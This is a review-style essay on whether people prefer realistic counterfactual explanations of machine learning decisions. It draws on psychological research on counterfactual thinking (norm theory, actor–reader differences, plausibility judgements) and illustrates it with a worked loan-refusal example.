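# Do people prefer realistic counterfactual explanations? The psychological evidence and what it means for machine learning

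## What makes a counterfactual explanation realistic

Counterfactual thinking means imagining alternatives to what has already happened. For example, a driver who has had an accident might think "if only I had taken the other road". Psychologists have studied such thoughts since the early 1980s. A counterfactual explanation applies this kind of thinking to a decision by stating how the inputs would have had to differ for the outcome to be different. Machine learning researchers have proposed more than a hundred methods for generating these explanations automatically, often for decisions that a model makes about people, such as whether to grant them credit.

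Many of these methods assume that people want the imagined alternative to be realistic. Experiments can test this assumption, but only once "realistic" is defined, and the word has had at least five meanings in this literature.

One example shows how they differ. A loan applicant earns 40,000 a year and owes 20,000. The lender's model subtracts debt from income and approves the loan if the result is at least 25,000. This applicant's result is 20,000, so the model rejects the application. A counterfactual explanation might be "if you had owed 15,000, you would have got the loan" or "if you had earned 45,000, you would have got the loan". Many others are possible, because any income at least 25,000 above the debt would lead to approval. An explanation method has to choose one, and telling it to choose the realistic one does not specify which.

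### Five meanings of the word

An alternative can be realistic in the sense that it stays close to the facts. Researchers call the total size of the changes proximity, and the closest counterfactual is the smallest change, by some distance measure, that alters the model's output. Which counterfactual is closest depends on the measure. Suppose the output would change if the debt fell by 5,000, if the income rose by 5,000, or if each changed by 2,500. If the method adds up the changes, all three options are equally close. If it uses straight-line distance, the split is closest, at about 3,500 rather than 5,000. A designer who also wants few features to change (sparsity) would reject the split because it changes two.

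Realistic can also mean typical of real cases. This is data plausibility, which machine learning papers usually just call "plausibility". *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) gives the standard definition, which is that the altered case should have a high likelihood under the distribution that produced the data. The reasoning is that if people much like the altered applicant already exist, it is possible to be such a person. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) accepts this reasoning up to a point but treats closeness to past data as an unreliable proxy for plausibility. For instance, if a model uses ethnicity, the data may be densest around the ethnic majority, and a method that favours dense regions may then give minorities worse explanations.

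Realism also depends on causal coherence, meaning whether the changes could occur together. Suppose our applicant can reach an income of 45,000 only by taking a course, and has to borrow the 3,000 fee. Debt then rises to 23,000, so the result is 22,000 and the model refuses again. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a credit model that uses income and length of employment. Moving to a better-paid job raises income but reduces length of employment, so the move may not be enough. An applicant who waits for a raise gains on both, and may need a smaller raise than the explanation specified.

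A counterfactual can be plausible given the data and still be impossible. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, give the example of advice to obtain a Master's degree while staying the same age. The advice alters only a feature that the person can change, and plenty of people of that age hold the degree, but the person can't earn one without getting older. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) reports that over a third of the generated counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, most of them because they added a degree without increasing the person's age.

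Perceived plausibility is how believable or possible a person judges an imagined alternative to be, so it depends on the reader as well as on the altered case. Psychologists disagree about what goes into it. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) find that the psychological literature variously uses "plausible" to mean easy to imagine, similar to what actually happened, likely, or consistent with what the person already knows. They distinguish all of these from computational plausibility, which a program can calculate without asking anyone.

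The last criterion is actionability, which is whether the person concerned could bring the change about. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) sort features into those a person can change directly, such as a bank balance, those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score, and those that cannot change, such as a birthplace. They also show that a change can be plausible given the data without being actionable. For example, the US refuses a visa to a doctoral student from the Middle East who wants to attend a conference, but grants visas to students from other countries with the same field and academic record. A counterfactual in which the student comes from one of those countries is plausible, but the student cannot act on it. Conversely, a person may take feasible steps and end up in a state so rare in the data that the model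 cannot classify it with confidence.

A counterfactual must be causally coherent to be actionable, but causal coherence is not enough. Mahajan and colleagues distinguish global feasibility, which holds for everyone, from local feasibility, which depends on one person's circumstances. Moving to another city breaks no causal law, but someone with family ties may still be unable to do it.

Some invented details about our applicant show how much the meanings of "realistic" differ. Suppose that in the lender's records, people who earn 40,000 to 45,000 mostly owe between 10,000 and 25,000, and another large group earns about 60,000 and owes about 30,000. The applicant can spare 100 a month. The applicant's entire debt is a car loan, which the dealer would cancel in exchange for the car.

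| Altered case | Close to the facts | Typical of real applicants | Causally coherent | Possible for this applicant within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 40,000, owes 15,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: repayment would take 50 months |
| Earns 45,000, owes 20,000 | Yes | Yes | No: the course adds 3,000 of debt | No |
| Earns 60,000, owes 30,000 | No | Yes | Yes: long study, large study loan | No |
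| Earns 40,000, owes nothing | No | No | Yes | Yes: the applicant gives up the car |

A method built for closeness or for typicality would reject the only suggestion this applicant could carry out in a year. The table has no column for believability because it can't be worked out from the lender's records or the applicant's budget, and measuring it would require asking people.

### Liking, understanding and acting

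Many studies treat "Do people prefer realistic explanations?" as a question about liking, and ask participants to rate how satisfied they are with an explanation or how much they trust it. But a person may like an explanation and learn little from it. To test understanding, an experimenter can take the explanations away, describe a new applicant and ask participants what the model will decide. Suppose a participant has read "if you had owed 15,000, you would have got the loan", which is true and clear, and wrongly concluded that the model refuses anyone who owes more than 15,000. The participant may like this explanation, but will predict a refusal for an applicant who earns 50,000 and owes 22,000. The model subtracts the debt from the income, gets 28,000 and approves the loan.

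Acting on an explanation is separate from understanding it or thinking well of it. A loan applicant may do both and still not repay any debt, because they don't have the money or because another lender is less trouble.

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two of the experiments in which liking and understanding did not increase together. In work by van der Waa and colleagues, counterfactual explanations raised satisfaction and trust without making participants significantly better at predicting the system. Wang and Yin found better prediction but no reliable gain in confidence or trust.

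Whether an explanation appears to help can depend on what researchers measure, even within one group of participants. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. Participants saw either no explanation, scores for the importance of each feature, a single counterfactual case, or a counterfactual that gave a range for each feature. With the AI's prediction and the explanation on screen, the people who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than those who saw no explanation. When the researchers removed the prediction and the explanation and asked participants what the AI would predict, no group did better than any other. In a last round, participants chose between their own estimate and the AI's. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI's more often than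 those who had seen no explanation, but only when they had full information about the house.

The same explanations helped on one measure of understanding, made no difference on another and increased reliance on the AI. The first measure is the weakest evidence of understanding, because a participant can do well on it by staying near the AI's figure. Röber and colleagues describe ranges as clearly superior to the other explanations, but this overstates their results. The single-case group fell just short of a significant advantage over the control group (p = 0.079), and the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another. Relying on an AI to price a house is a kind of action, but it is very different from paying off a loan because a model predicted it would help.

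### How the question arose

The idea of explaining automated decisions by minimal changes became popular through a legal argument. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation had started a debate about whether people have a right to an explanation of decisions that algorithms make about them, and companies objected that their models were too complex to explain and too valuable to disclose. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed a kind of explanation that avoids both objections. It would tell the person which values would have produced a different result, with all other variables held constant, without revealing the model's internal workings. Ideally, those values would differ as little as possible from the person's actual ones.

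They gave such explanations three aims: to help people understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it and to tell them what they could change to get a different result in future. Close counterfactuals serve some of these aims better than others. Our applicant learns exactly where the threshold lies from "if you had owed 15,000", because 40,000 minus 15,000 is exactly 25,000. The typical case of 60,000 and 30,000 is less informative because its result, 30,000, is well past the threshold. Even an impossible change can be the most useful one for contesting a decision. If the closest counterfactual alters an applicant's race, the applicant cannot act on it, but it is evidence that the decision depended on race.

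Wachter and colleagues wrote that a counterfactual's relevance depends not only on how small the change is, but also on whether the variable can change and how probable the change is in the real world. They suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career so that the result would be a realistic possibility. In their own tests, they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, which the dataset coded as 0 or 1. An unconstrained search for the closest counterfactual returned students whose race was 0.9 or −0.4. They concluded that it was at least as important for a solution to come from a "possible world" as to be close.

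Later methods responded to this warning by making realism part of the search for counterfactuals. *FACE* (2019), for example, argues that existing counterfactuals "may prescribe unachievable goals", and looks for alternatives in dense regions of the data that a person could reach through a chain of cases that also lie in dense regions. Other methods added causal rules or lists of features that must not change. Psychological research seemed to support this approach. Tim Miller's review of the social science of explanation had persuaded many computer scientists that counterfactuals come naturally to people, and in 2019 the psychologist Ruth Byrne drew recommendations for explanation systems from experiments on human reasoning. But hardly anyone had tested whether the people who received these explanations noticed the added realism or did better because of it.

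*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 distinct methods. Nearly all were presented as producing plausible explanations, but their developers defined plausibility differently, as closeness to the original case, use of the right features, faithfulness to the data, or construction from real cases. The support for these claims was mostly intuition, backed by circular computational scores. For example, a method that generates cases within the data distribution gets a good plausibility score because the score measures whether cases fall within that distribution. The survey found no rating studies showing that more plausible counterfactuals are more similar to the facts, and no agreement on which distance measure matches people's sense of distance. A close counterfactual can also be implausible, since a house with 2.312 rooms is very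 close to a house with two rooms but makes no sense.

The figures cited from the survey's count of user tests do not all measure the same thing. Of the 117 papers surveyed, 36 (31%) reported a user study of any kind. Fewer tested a specific method on people. The survey gives this figure as 21% in one place and as 25 of the 100 method papers in another, probably because the 21% is 25 out of all 117 papers. Only 7 of the 100 method papers compared one method with another in a user study.

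Later writers have quoted all of these figures, not always with the right label. Kuhl and colleagues give the broadest count, one study in three. Domnich and colleagues say about 21% of 100 studies, which pairs the percentage from one total with the other total. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) correctly gives 21% for user evaluations and 7% for comparative ones. Röber and colleagues state that only 7% of method papers perform any type of user evaluation. They took the figure from *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), which took it from the survey, and at some point the narrowest count was mistaken for the broadest. The literature also contains the figure "fewer than 20%" of almost 120 papers, which matches none of the survey's own numbers, though 25 out of 117 is close. For explainable AI as a whole, *Fewer Than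 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a far lower share, but it searched titles and abstracts for terms that suggest human testing, which would miss any user test an abstract leaves out.

The 7% matters most for the question of realism. Most of the user studies that Keane and colleagues reviewed found counterfactual explanations useful, but many compared them with no explanation at all. Such a comparison can show that counterfactuals help, but not that a realistic one helps more than a merely close one. Testing that requires an experiment that gives different people different sorts of counterfactual for the same decisions. Keane and colleagues called for such work on which distance measure tracks people's judgements, how many changed features people will tolerate, how they regard features they cannot alter, and whether they can tell when an altered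 case falls outside the data. In the meantime, they kept distance as a rough but reasonable proxy for quality. Five years later, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) finds that researchers still typically introduce their automated measures without empirical grounding.

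## Which parts of an event people change when they imagine it otherwise

Psychologists usually study counterfactual thinking by asking people to complete a sentence that begins "if only". Participants read about an event that ended badly, or go through one themselves, and then write how it could have gone better. They can change anything, but most of their answers change the same few parts of the event. Psychologists call these readily changed parts mutable. A designer who wants explanations to match human thinking could start with them, although people may also find alternatives plausible even if they would seldom think of them themselves.

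### The missed flight and the unusual route

Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed in *The Simulation Heuristic* that people often judge what might have happened by running a kind of mental simulation. People judge how close a different ending was by how easily the simulation produces it.

In one of their stories, Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after their two flights were due to leave. Mr Crane learns that his flight left on time, and Mr Tees learns that his was delayed and left only five minutes ago. When Kahneman and Tversky asked students which man was more upset, 96% chose Mr Tees. Both men had expected to miss their flights and both did, so Mr Tees was objectively no worse off. They argued that he was more upset because it is easier to imagine arriving five minutes earlier than half an hour earlier.

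In their other story, Mr Jones, whose wife is ill at home, is killed while driving back from the office. As he often does, he brakes hard at an amber light he could easily have driven through. When the light changes he sets off, and a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car at top speed. In one version, Mr Jones left work at the usual time but took the shore road to enjoy the view on an unusually clear day. In the other, he took his usual route but left early because his wife had asked him to do some chores. Students wrote down how his family and friends might have continued the thought "if only".

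The table gives the first change each student mentioned. The percentages come from the published counts, which add up to 65 and 62 answers, although the text reports 62 and 61 students.

| First change mentioned | Unusual route, usual time | Usual route, unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 51% | 13% |
| The time he left | 3% | 26% |
| His braking at the amber light | 22% | 31% |
| The truck driver's presence | 20% | 29% |
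| Something else | 5% | 2% |

Psychologists call the tendency to turn something unusual back into its usual form the exceptionality effect. *Examining the Preparatory Function of Counterfactual Thinking* (Bogani, 2023) describes the result as a majority changing the route in one version and the time in the other, but only about half the students changed the unusual route. Only a quarter changed the unusual time, fewer than changed the braking or the truck driver. The effect is much clearer among the 59 students who changed either the route or the time, of whom 49 (83%) changed whichever was unusual.

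Kahneman and Tversky called a change "downhill" if it removes something surprising, "uphill" if it introduces something unlikely, and "horizontal" if it replaces one arbitrary value with another that is just as likely. They found that uphill changes were fairly rare and that nobody made a horizontal one. For instance, no student wrote that Mr Jones would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, although this is true and would be the closest counterfactual by most distance measures. Explanation methods routinely produce this kind of alternative, such as "if you had owed 15,000", which replaces one value of a continuous variable with another.

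The terms "downhill" and "uphill" come from cross-country skiing, where a short run down can mean a long climb back. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that the psychological distance from an exception to the norm is likewise shorter than the distance from the norm to the exception. The usual distance measures in machine learning give the same figure in both directions. Suppose two loan applicants both owe 20,000. One has owed that much for years, and the other normally owes 15,000 but borrowed 5,000 last month for an emergency. Reducing the debt by 5,000 is the same distance for both, but only the second applicant would be returning to normal, so the second should think of the change more readily.

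They also suggested that the preference for downhill changes makes imagined alternatives realistic. This realism differs from data plausibility, which depends on what is common among all the cases in a dataset. For Mr Jones, the usual route is the one he normally takes, whatever other bankers do.

The braking does not fit this account well. Mr Jones braked out of habit, so driving through the light would have been the exception, yet about a quarter of all the students changed the braking. He could, however, have acted differently, and later experiments suggest that this matters.

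People also tend to change something about whoever they are most concerned with, a tendency Kahneman and Tversky called the focus rule. In another version of their story, the truck driver, now called Tom, quarrels with his father, grabs some keys from the living-room table and drives off. Of the students who answered on behalf of Tom's relatives, 68% removed Tom from the scene, mostly by keeping the keys off the table. Of those who answered for Mr Jones's relatives, only 28% mentioned Tom.

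### Norm theory and its exceptions

Kahneman and the psychologist Dale Miller developed these ideas into norm theory in 1986. *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality* (Xie and Beck, 2022) summarizes a norm as what people expect of an event, given their general knowledge and past experience. An event that fits its norm brings few alternatives to mind. When an event departs from its norm, people form a counterfactual thought by imagining it going the normal way. The theory thus predicts both when people will think "if only" and what they will change.

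Later experiments found limits to the exceptionality effect. Gavanski and Wells (1989) used a story about an outstanding student who takes an exam. Some earlier events are unusual, such as the student's mother suddenly falling ill, and others are ordinary, such as the student feeling nervous. Participants focused on the unusual events only when the student failed, which was the unusual result. Bogani notes that other researchers have failed to find the effect, or have reversed it by varying how good an outcome the imagined change would bring.

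The reason for an unusual action also affects whether people imagine it otherwise. Dixon and Byrne (2011) point out that if Mr Jones took the scenic route to collect medicine for his sick wife, people's "if only" thoughts do not focus on the route. In the original study, he took the scenic route for the view but left early to help his wife, which may help to explain why twice as many students undid the route as the early departure.

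Trabasso and Bartolone (2003) raised a more serious objection. The original texts explained the unusual element but not the usual one, so the explanation alone may have made the unusual element easier to bring to mind. On this view, the students changed whatever the story had drawn their attention to, and the experiment provides no evidence that they were restoring a norm. But explanations must do more than draw attention, because a good one can also make people leave an action alone. The safest reading is that people often return unusual things to normal, but do so less if the person in the story had a good reason or if a different change would help more.

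### Order and action

When several events lead to an outcome, their order affects which one people undo. In a scenario from Miller and Gunasegaram (1990), Jones and Cooper each toss a coin, and each wins $1,000 if the coins match. Jones tosses first and gets a head. Cooper then gets a tail, so neither wins. A different result on either toss would have won them the money, but most participants imagined Cooper's coin coming up heads, and they expected Cooper to feel guiltier than Jones.

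The pattern reverses if each event causes the next. Wells and colleagues (1987) described a man who drives across town to a stereo sale. He gets a speeding ticket, takes a shortcut to make up the time and punctures a tyre. The delay leaves him in rush-hour traffic, and he arrives too late. Participants mostly undid the first event in the chain. Segura and colleagues (2002) suggested that people treat the first of several events as fixed unless they are thinking about causes, in which case they consider what would have happened without it. Bogani objects that Segura and colleagues never explained why the first event should seem fixed.

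Causal order could make an applicant's own counterfactuals differ from those of an explanation method. Suppose someone loses a job, borrows money to pay the rent and is then refused a loan because of the debt. The experiments suggest that this person will think "if only I hadn't lost my job". If the lender's model has no record of the lost job, a method that searches over the model's inputs can only produce counterfactuals with a smaller debt or a higher income.

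People also undo actions more readily than failures to act. In the standard story, two investors, George and Paul, both end the year with shares in company B and would have been $1,200 better off with shares in company A. George had owned shares in A and switched to B. Paul already owned shares in B and considered switching to A, but didn't. Most people expect George to feel more regret. Byrne and McEleney (2000) proposed that people think of two states of the world when someone acts, one before the action and one after, so they already have an alternative in mind, whereas they think of only one state when someone does nothing.

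Gilovich and Medvec (1994) found that the tendency to imagine undoing actions more than failures to act reversed when people looked back over a long period. Byrne and McEleney's later results suggest that the tendency holds more widely, and fails mainly where acting could have led to a better outcome in the long run. An applicant may therefore think "if only I hadn't bought that car" sooner than "if only I had started saving", even if either change would have produced the same balance.

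### Control for readers and for actors

Girotto, Legrenzi and Rizzo (1991) tested whether people prefer to change what a person could have controlled. In their story, Mr Bianchi is delayed on his way home by obstacles in the road and by his own decision to stop at a bar. He arrives too late to save his wife, who is dying of a heart attack. When asked to list changes in order of importance, participants tended to put the stop at the bar first. One explanation is that outside forces seem to constrain a person's decisions less than they constrain other events, so a different decision is easier to imagine.

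This controllability effect covers some cases that exceptionality does not. Dixon and Byrne note that people will imagine even a usual action otherwise if the person who took it could control it, as in "if only he did not make his usual stop at a bar". The same could be true of Mr Jones's habit of braking at amber lights.

All these participants were reading about someone else. Girotto, Ferrante and colleagues (2007), in *Postdecisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers*, reported eight studies that compared readers with actors, who had gone through the event themselves. In the basic task, a person chooses between two envelopes, one with an easy multiplication problem and the other with a difficult one, and has 30 seconds to solve the problem inside. When the person in the story failed, readers typically wrote that things would have been better if she had chosen the other envelope.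 Actors who had failed the same task changed a feature of the problem rather than their own choice, writing things like "if only I had had more time".

Girotto and colleagues attributed the difference between actors' and readers' answers to the information each group has. Someone who has just attempted a multiplication problem against the clock knows how short 30 seconds is, while a reader knows little beyond the few facts in the story, and the choice of envelope is prominent among them. A wish to avoid self-blame seems unlikely to explain the difference, because in a later study people who only watched someone else attempt the problem answered as actors did, although they had no failure of their own to excuse.

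In *"If Only" Counterfactual Thoughts about Cooperative and Uncooperative Decisions in Social Dilemmas* (2021), Pighin, Byrne and Tentori looked for the same difference in two-player games. Their first experiment used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player decides whether to cooperate without knowing the other's decision. If both cooperate, each wins three chocolates, and if neither does, each wins one. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets five. Half of the 152 students played the game, against an opponent who was in fact fictitious, and half read about a student who played it.

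Of the actors who had cooperated and won nothing, 71% changed the other player's decision, while 92% of people who read a story with the same result changed the protagonist's own decision. In a second game, the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation gives both players the highest payoff, 73% of actors changed something outside their control after a bad outcome, while 68% of readers changed the protagonist's choice. Actors and readers differed in the same way in a third game, Chicken.

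The payoffs could have affected the first result. A player who had cooperated and won nothing would have gained one chocolate by deciding differently, but three if the other player had. Actors may have imagined the more profitable change because they got the chocolates themselves. Pighin and colleagues checked this with 33 more readers, who received whatever the protagonist won. These readers, like the others, mostly changed the protagonist's decision.

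Actors changed other people's behaviour even when they had no failure to excuse. When they had won the maximum and had to imagine a worse result, 85% in the first game and 75% in the second changed something outside their control. Readers of stories with a good outcome gave more mixed answers. In the first game, 49% changed something outside the protagonist's control, 20% changed something within it and 31% changed both.

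After a bad outcome in either of the first two games, readers also expected the protagonist to regret the decision more than actors said they regretted theirs. The two groups' ratings of disappointment with the other player's choice did not differ reliably. Readers may similarly overestimate the effect of the near miss in the story of the missed flights. Xie and Beck cite work by Gilbert and colleagues (2004) suggesting that real near misses affect people less than imagined ones, or not at all.

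But people who have lived through an event sometimes imagine changing their own behaviour. Davis and colleagues (1995) interviewed parents who had lost a baby to sudden infant death syndrome, which has no known cause. Of the parents who still imagined how things could have been different after 18 months, most focused on their own behaviour, although nothing they did could reasonably have been expected to prevent the death. The students in the laboratory answered immediately after their game or arithmetic problem, so time may matter as well as role. However, bereavement differs from those tasks in too many other ways for the comparison to establish this.

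### Improving the past and improving the future

Participants in most of these experiments had no reason to think about what they would do next. Ferrante and colleagues (2013) asked people who had just failed a task to complete one of two sentences. Some wrote how things would have been better, and others wrote how things would be better in the next game. Psychologists call thoughts of the second kind prefactuals. Of the thoughts about the past, 43% concerned something the participant could control, such as concentration, compared with 78% of the thoughts about the future. After the same kind of failure, people seem to imagine changing their circumstances when they think about the past, but changing what they do when they think about the future.

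Mercier and colleagues (2017) tested how general this asymmetry is. In their first study, 126 Italian students had three minutes to find words in a grid of letters. The researchers told them at random that they had succeeded or failed, and said they would soon do a similar puzzle. In the second study, 199 people in the United States had 20 seconds to use a set of clues to order five individuals by height, and received accurate feedback. Participants who had succeeded wrote how things could have been worse, or could be worse next time. The table shows the share whose first answer was something they could control.

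| Task and result | Thinking about the past | Thinking about the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Word search, failed | 35% | 77% |
| Word search, succeeded | 20% | 60% |
| Ordering by height, failed | 9% | 61% |
| Ordering by height, succeeded | 11% | 45% |

The gap appears in every row, and *Comparing the functional benefits of counterfactual and prefactual thinking* (2021) replicated it with another cognitive task. It also shows that participants could think of things they controlled, since they produced plenty when asked about the next attempt.

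The percentages depend on a strict definition of control. Mercier and colleagues counted a feature as controllable only if the participant could change it before the next round, so "if I had slept more" and "if I had trained more in this sort of quiz" counted as uncontrollable. Both are sensible plans for someone with a month to prepare, and a refused applicant often has that long. The 9% in particular therefore probably understates how often such an applicant would think of something useful.

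### Do these thoughts prepare people to do better?

The asymmetry bears on a dispute about why people think counterfactually. Epstude and Roese (2008) argued that the main function of counterfactual thinking is to manage behaviour. According to this functional theory, when someone fails to reach a goal, thoughts about what they might have done come to mind and help them do better next time. Critics often call the theory's central claim the preparatory hypothesis.

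Epstude and Roese described two ways this could work. In the content-specific pathway, the thought identifies an action and the person then intends to take it. For example, an applicant thinks "if only I had paid off more of the car loan" and decides to pay off more each month. In the content-neutral pathway, the same thought makes the applicant more determined in general, and they might look for a better-paid job or compare lenders. The theory also allows for other uses, such as imagining alternatives to feel better when there seems to be no chance of improving.

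If counterfactual thinking mainly serves to prepare people for the future, people who have just failed should mostly think of things they can change. Readers do this when they imagine how a fictional character could have avoided failing, but people who have failed themselves mostly don't. Petrocelli and colleagues (2012) argued that people who mentally undo the problem rather than their own behaviour are less likely to change that behaviour usefully. Mercier and colleagues asked some participants who had failed for any change that would have made things better, and others for a change that would help them or someone else in a similar task. Participants named relatively few changes within their control unless the researchers explicitly asked for useful ones. People can evidently use the past to prepare for the future, but in these tasks they did not do so by default.

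Defenders of the functional theory replied that the tasks were at fault. One suggestion was that participants had few decisions of their own to reconsider, because they had not chosen to do the tasks and experimenters had set everything up. Bogani answers that the evidence for this came from recollections of past events, which are hard to compare with thoughts about a task that has just ended. Fernandez and colleagues (2022) later varied the extent to which participants initiated an anagram task themselves, and this did not affect what participants changed when they imagined the task going differently.

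The other suggestion was that sums and logic puzzles offer few ways to do better. Bogani designed a video game to meet this objection. Players had 12 shots at a moving target. Before each shot they could see the target's speed and size, the size of the obstacles and the strength of the wind, so they had many strategies to consider. In the published version of the experiments, players still tended to change things outside their control, especially if they had played a difficult version. Some later adopted actions they had mentioned in their counterfactuals. But thinking counterfactually did not improve their scores, which is evidence against the content-neutral pathway as well.

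But the evidence on performance is mixed. Hammell and Chan (2016) found that people did better at two physical tasks after considering counterfactuals. And Byrne (2026), who co-wrote the social dilemma experiments, still says in *Imaginative Thought* that counterfactual imagination may be a key mechanism for learning how to prevent bad outcomes. The two positions are compatible if people can use counterfactuals to prepare but don't usually have them for that reason. The data don't fit well with the stronger claim that thoughts after a failure will normally concern what the person could do differently.

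People may have other reasons for wanting to know how things could have been. In three further experiments, Bogani let participants find out what they would have got from an option they had not chosen. Many chose to find out even when the information could not help them in later rounds. Bogani, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions*, discuss this curiosity as a way of managing regret. An applicant who asks a lender what would have led to approval may also be curious and have no plan to change anything.

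### What people infer from someone else's counterfactual

In all these experiments people produced their own alternatives, but a lender's explanation gives the applicant an alternative that someone else produced. Xie and Beck studied what people conclude about an event when they hear another person think counterfactually about it. They took the classic stories, removed the details about closeness, control or exceptionality, and added a comment by one of the characters. The comment was counterfactual in one version and only described what had happened in the other.

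Their first experiment used a missed flight and a fire in an uninsured apartment. Each of 42 students read both versions of both stories and judged which character had come closer to avoiding the outcome. For the flight, 33 (79%) chose the character who had spoken counterfactually, and for the fire, 34 (81%) did. In another experiment, 49 students read about two men who had arrived home late and judged which had stopped at a bar and which had met a flock of sheep. All but two thought that the man who spoke counterfactually had chosen to stop at the bar. In the last experiment, 85 of 120 students (71%) thought that the driver whose wife spoke counterfactually after his accident had taken an unusual route.

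Whether the character expressed one counterfactual or several made no significant difference. But the inference about closeness was weaker when participants had no second version to compare. In the remaining experiment, 80 students read one version of each story, always with a counterfactual comment, and judged how near the miss had been. For the fire, 52 (65%) chose an interval of three days over six months. For the flight, only 27 (34%) thought the plane had left five minutes before the character arrived rather than an hour. Some explained that planes usually leave on time.

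Xie and Beck suggest that listeners take a counterfactual as a sign that something departed from the norm, and then infer how it did. The comparisons made this easy, since participants had to assign the bar to one man and the sheep to the other with only the comments to go on. The samples were also small and mostly female psychology students. The experiments show that people can draw these inferences, but not how often they do so when they hear a single remark.

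An applicant who earns 40,000 and reads "if you had earned 45,000, you would have got the loan" might conclude that the decision was close and that a higher salary was within reach. Neither follows from the statement alone. The applicant may have had no way to earn more, and whether 5,000 is a small gap depends on how far other applicants fall short. Applicants may give the wording less weight if the lender sends every refused person a sentence of the same form, but Xie and Beck did not test automated statements.

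### The refused applicant

An applicant whom a lender has just refused is in the same position as the actors in these experiments. If applicants think as those actors did, they will first imagine the lender doing something differently, such as setting a lower threshold or asking about overtime on the form. An explanation such as "if you had owed 15,000" instead changes something about the applicant.

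The explanation is still worth giving despite this mismatch. If actors change the features of a problem because they know those best, an applicant may not think of having a smaller debt because nobody outside the lender knows how much the debt counted. The explanation then supplies an alternative that the applicant was unlikely to find alone. The applicant's own thought, such as "If only they had counted my overtime", may do little to prepare the applicant for the next application, but it could be good grounds for contesting the decision, which is one of the purposes that Wachter and colleagues gave counterfactual explanations.

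The difference between how people imagine the past and the future suggests that wording could matter. "If you had owed 15,000, you would have got the loan" directs the applicant's attention to the past, where actors tend to dwell on things they could not control. "If you owe 15,000 when you apply again, you will get the loan" directs it to the next attempt, where people readily think about their own actions. The second wording is also a promise, which the lender can keep only if the model and the applicant's other details stay the same. It does not follow that either wording would make people more willing to act.

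Researchers who test explanations often ask participants to read about a fictional applicant who has been turned down. These participants would probably think first of changes within the applicant's control, so they may be more receptive to an explanation that suggests one. They may also expect the applicant to feel more regret than a real applicant would. A method could therefore do well in such a test because its suggestions match how people think about strangers.

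Real applicants also differ from the actors in the laboratory, who spent a few minutes on a task for chocolates, raffle tickets or a small payment. A loan refusal can follow from years of decisions, and the applicant may think about it for months. The evidence from the bereaved parents suggests that thoughts about one's own conduct can persist long after the event. An applicant may think mostly about the lender's rules when reading an explanation on the day of the refusal, and about the car when rereading it three months later.

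## How people judge whether an imagined alternative is plausible

People can find an alternative plausible even if they would never have thought of it. None of the students who read about Mr Jones imagined him reaching the junction two seconds earlier, but most people would probably accept that he could have. Research on what makes an alternative plausible has mostly followed two ideas. One is that people compare the alternative with what happened. The other is that they judge how likely it was, or how well it fits what they know about the world. These criteria often lead to the same judgement, because a small departure from the facts is often likely, but they can also lead people to prefer different explanations.

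### Similarity to the actual world

In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis proposed an account of what makes a statement of the form "if A had happened, B would have happened" true. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Roughly, the statement is true if B happens in the worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. On this account, "If the applicant had owed 15,000, the lender would have approved the loan" is true because, in the most similar worlds with the smaller debt, the applicant still earns 40,000 and the lender still uses the same rule. Worlds in which the lender has also raised its threshold don't count, because they differ from ours more than the smaller debt requires.

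Lewis's account concerns truth, and a true counterfactual can still describe a far-fetched event. For example, the lender would also have approved the loan if the applicant had won the lottery and repaid everything. In *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity*, Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017) turned the account into a psychological claim, while acknowledging that Lewis had not meant it as one. They proposed that people find an imagined event more plausible when they think the world in which it happens is more similar to the actual one.

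To test this, they analysed data from 44 people who had each described 17 bad and 17 good experiences from the past five years. A week later, participants spent 12.5 seconds imagining a better or a worse version of each experience. For example, someone who had tripped over a backpack in a lecture hall imagined jumping over it instead. The next day, participants imagined every alternative again and rated it from 1 to 7 for plausibility, similarity to the real event and ease of imagining.

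Similarity correlated with plausibility at 0.41 for better versions and 0.42 for worse ones. The correlations for ease were significantly lower, at 0.22 and 0.15. Similarity was therefore the best predictor that Stanley and colleagues measured, but it accounted for only about 17% of the variation in plausibility. Their best statistical models, which added other predictors, accounted for 24% of the variation for better versions and 18% for worse ones.

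The correlations also treat about 1,300 ratings as if each came from a different person. Participants who give high ratings on every scale raise the correlation between similarity and plausibility, even if they do not judge plausibility by similarity. But they would also raise the correlation for ease, so this probably does not explain why the correlation for similarity was stronger.

The average ratings fit the theory less well. Participants thought that better versions of good experiences were much more similar to the original than worse versions were (3.99 against 2.72). In the study's models, plausibility rose by about 0.4 for each point of similarity, so the better versions should have been about half a point more plausible, but the actual difference was 0.08. Something other than similarity must have made the worse versions more believable, perhaps a feeling that good things easily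 go wrong.

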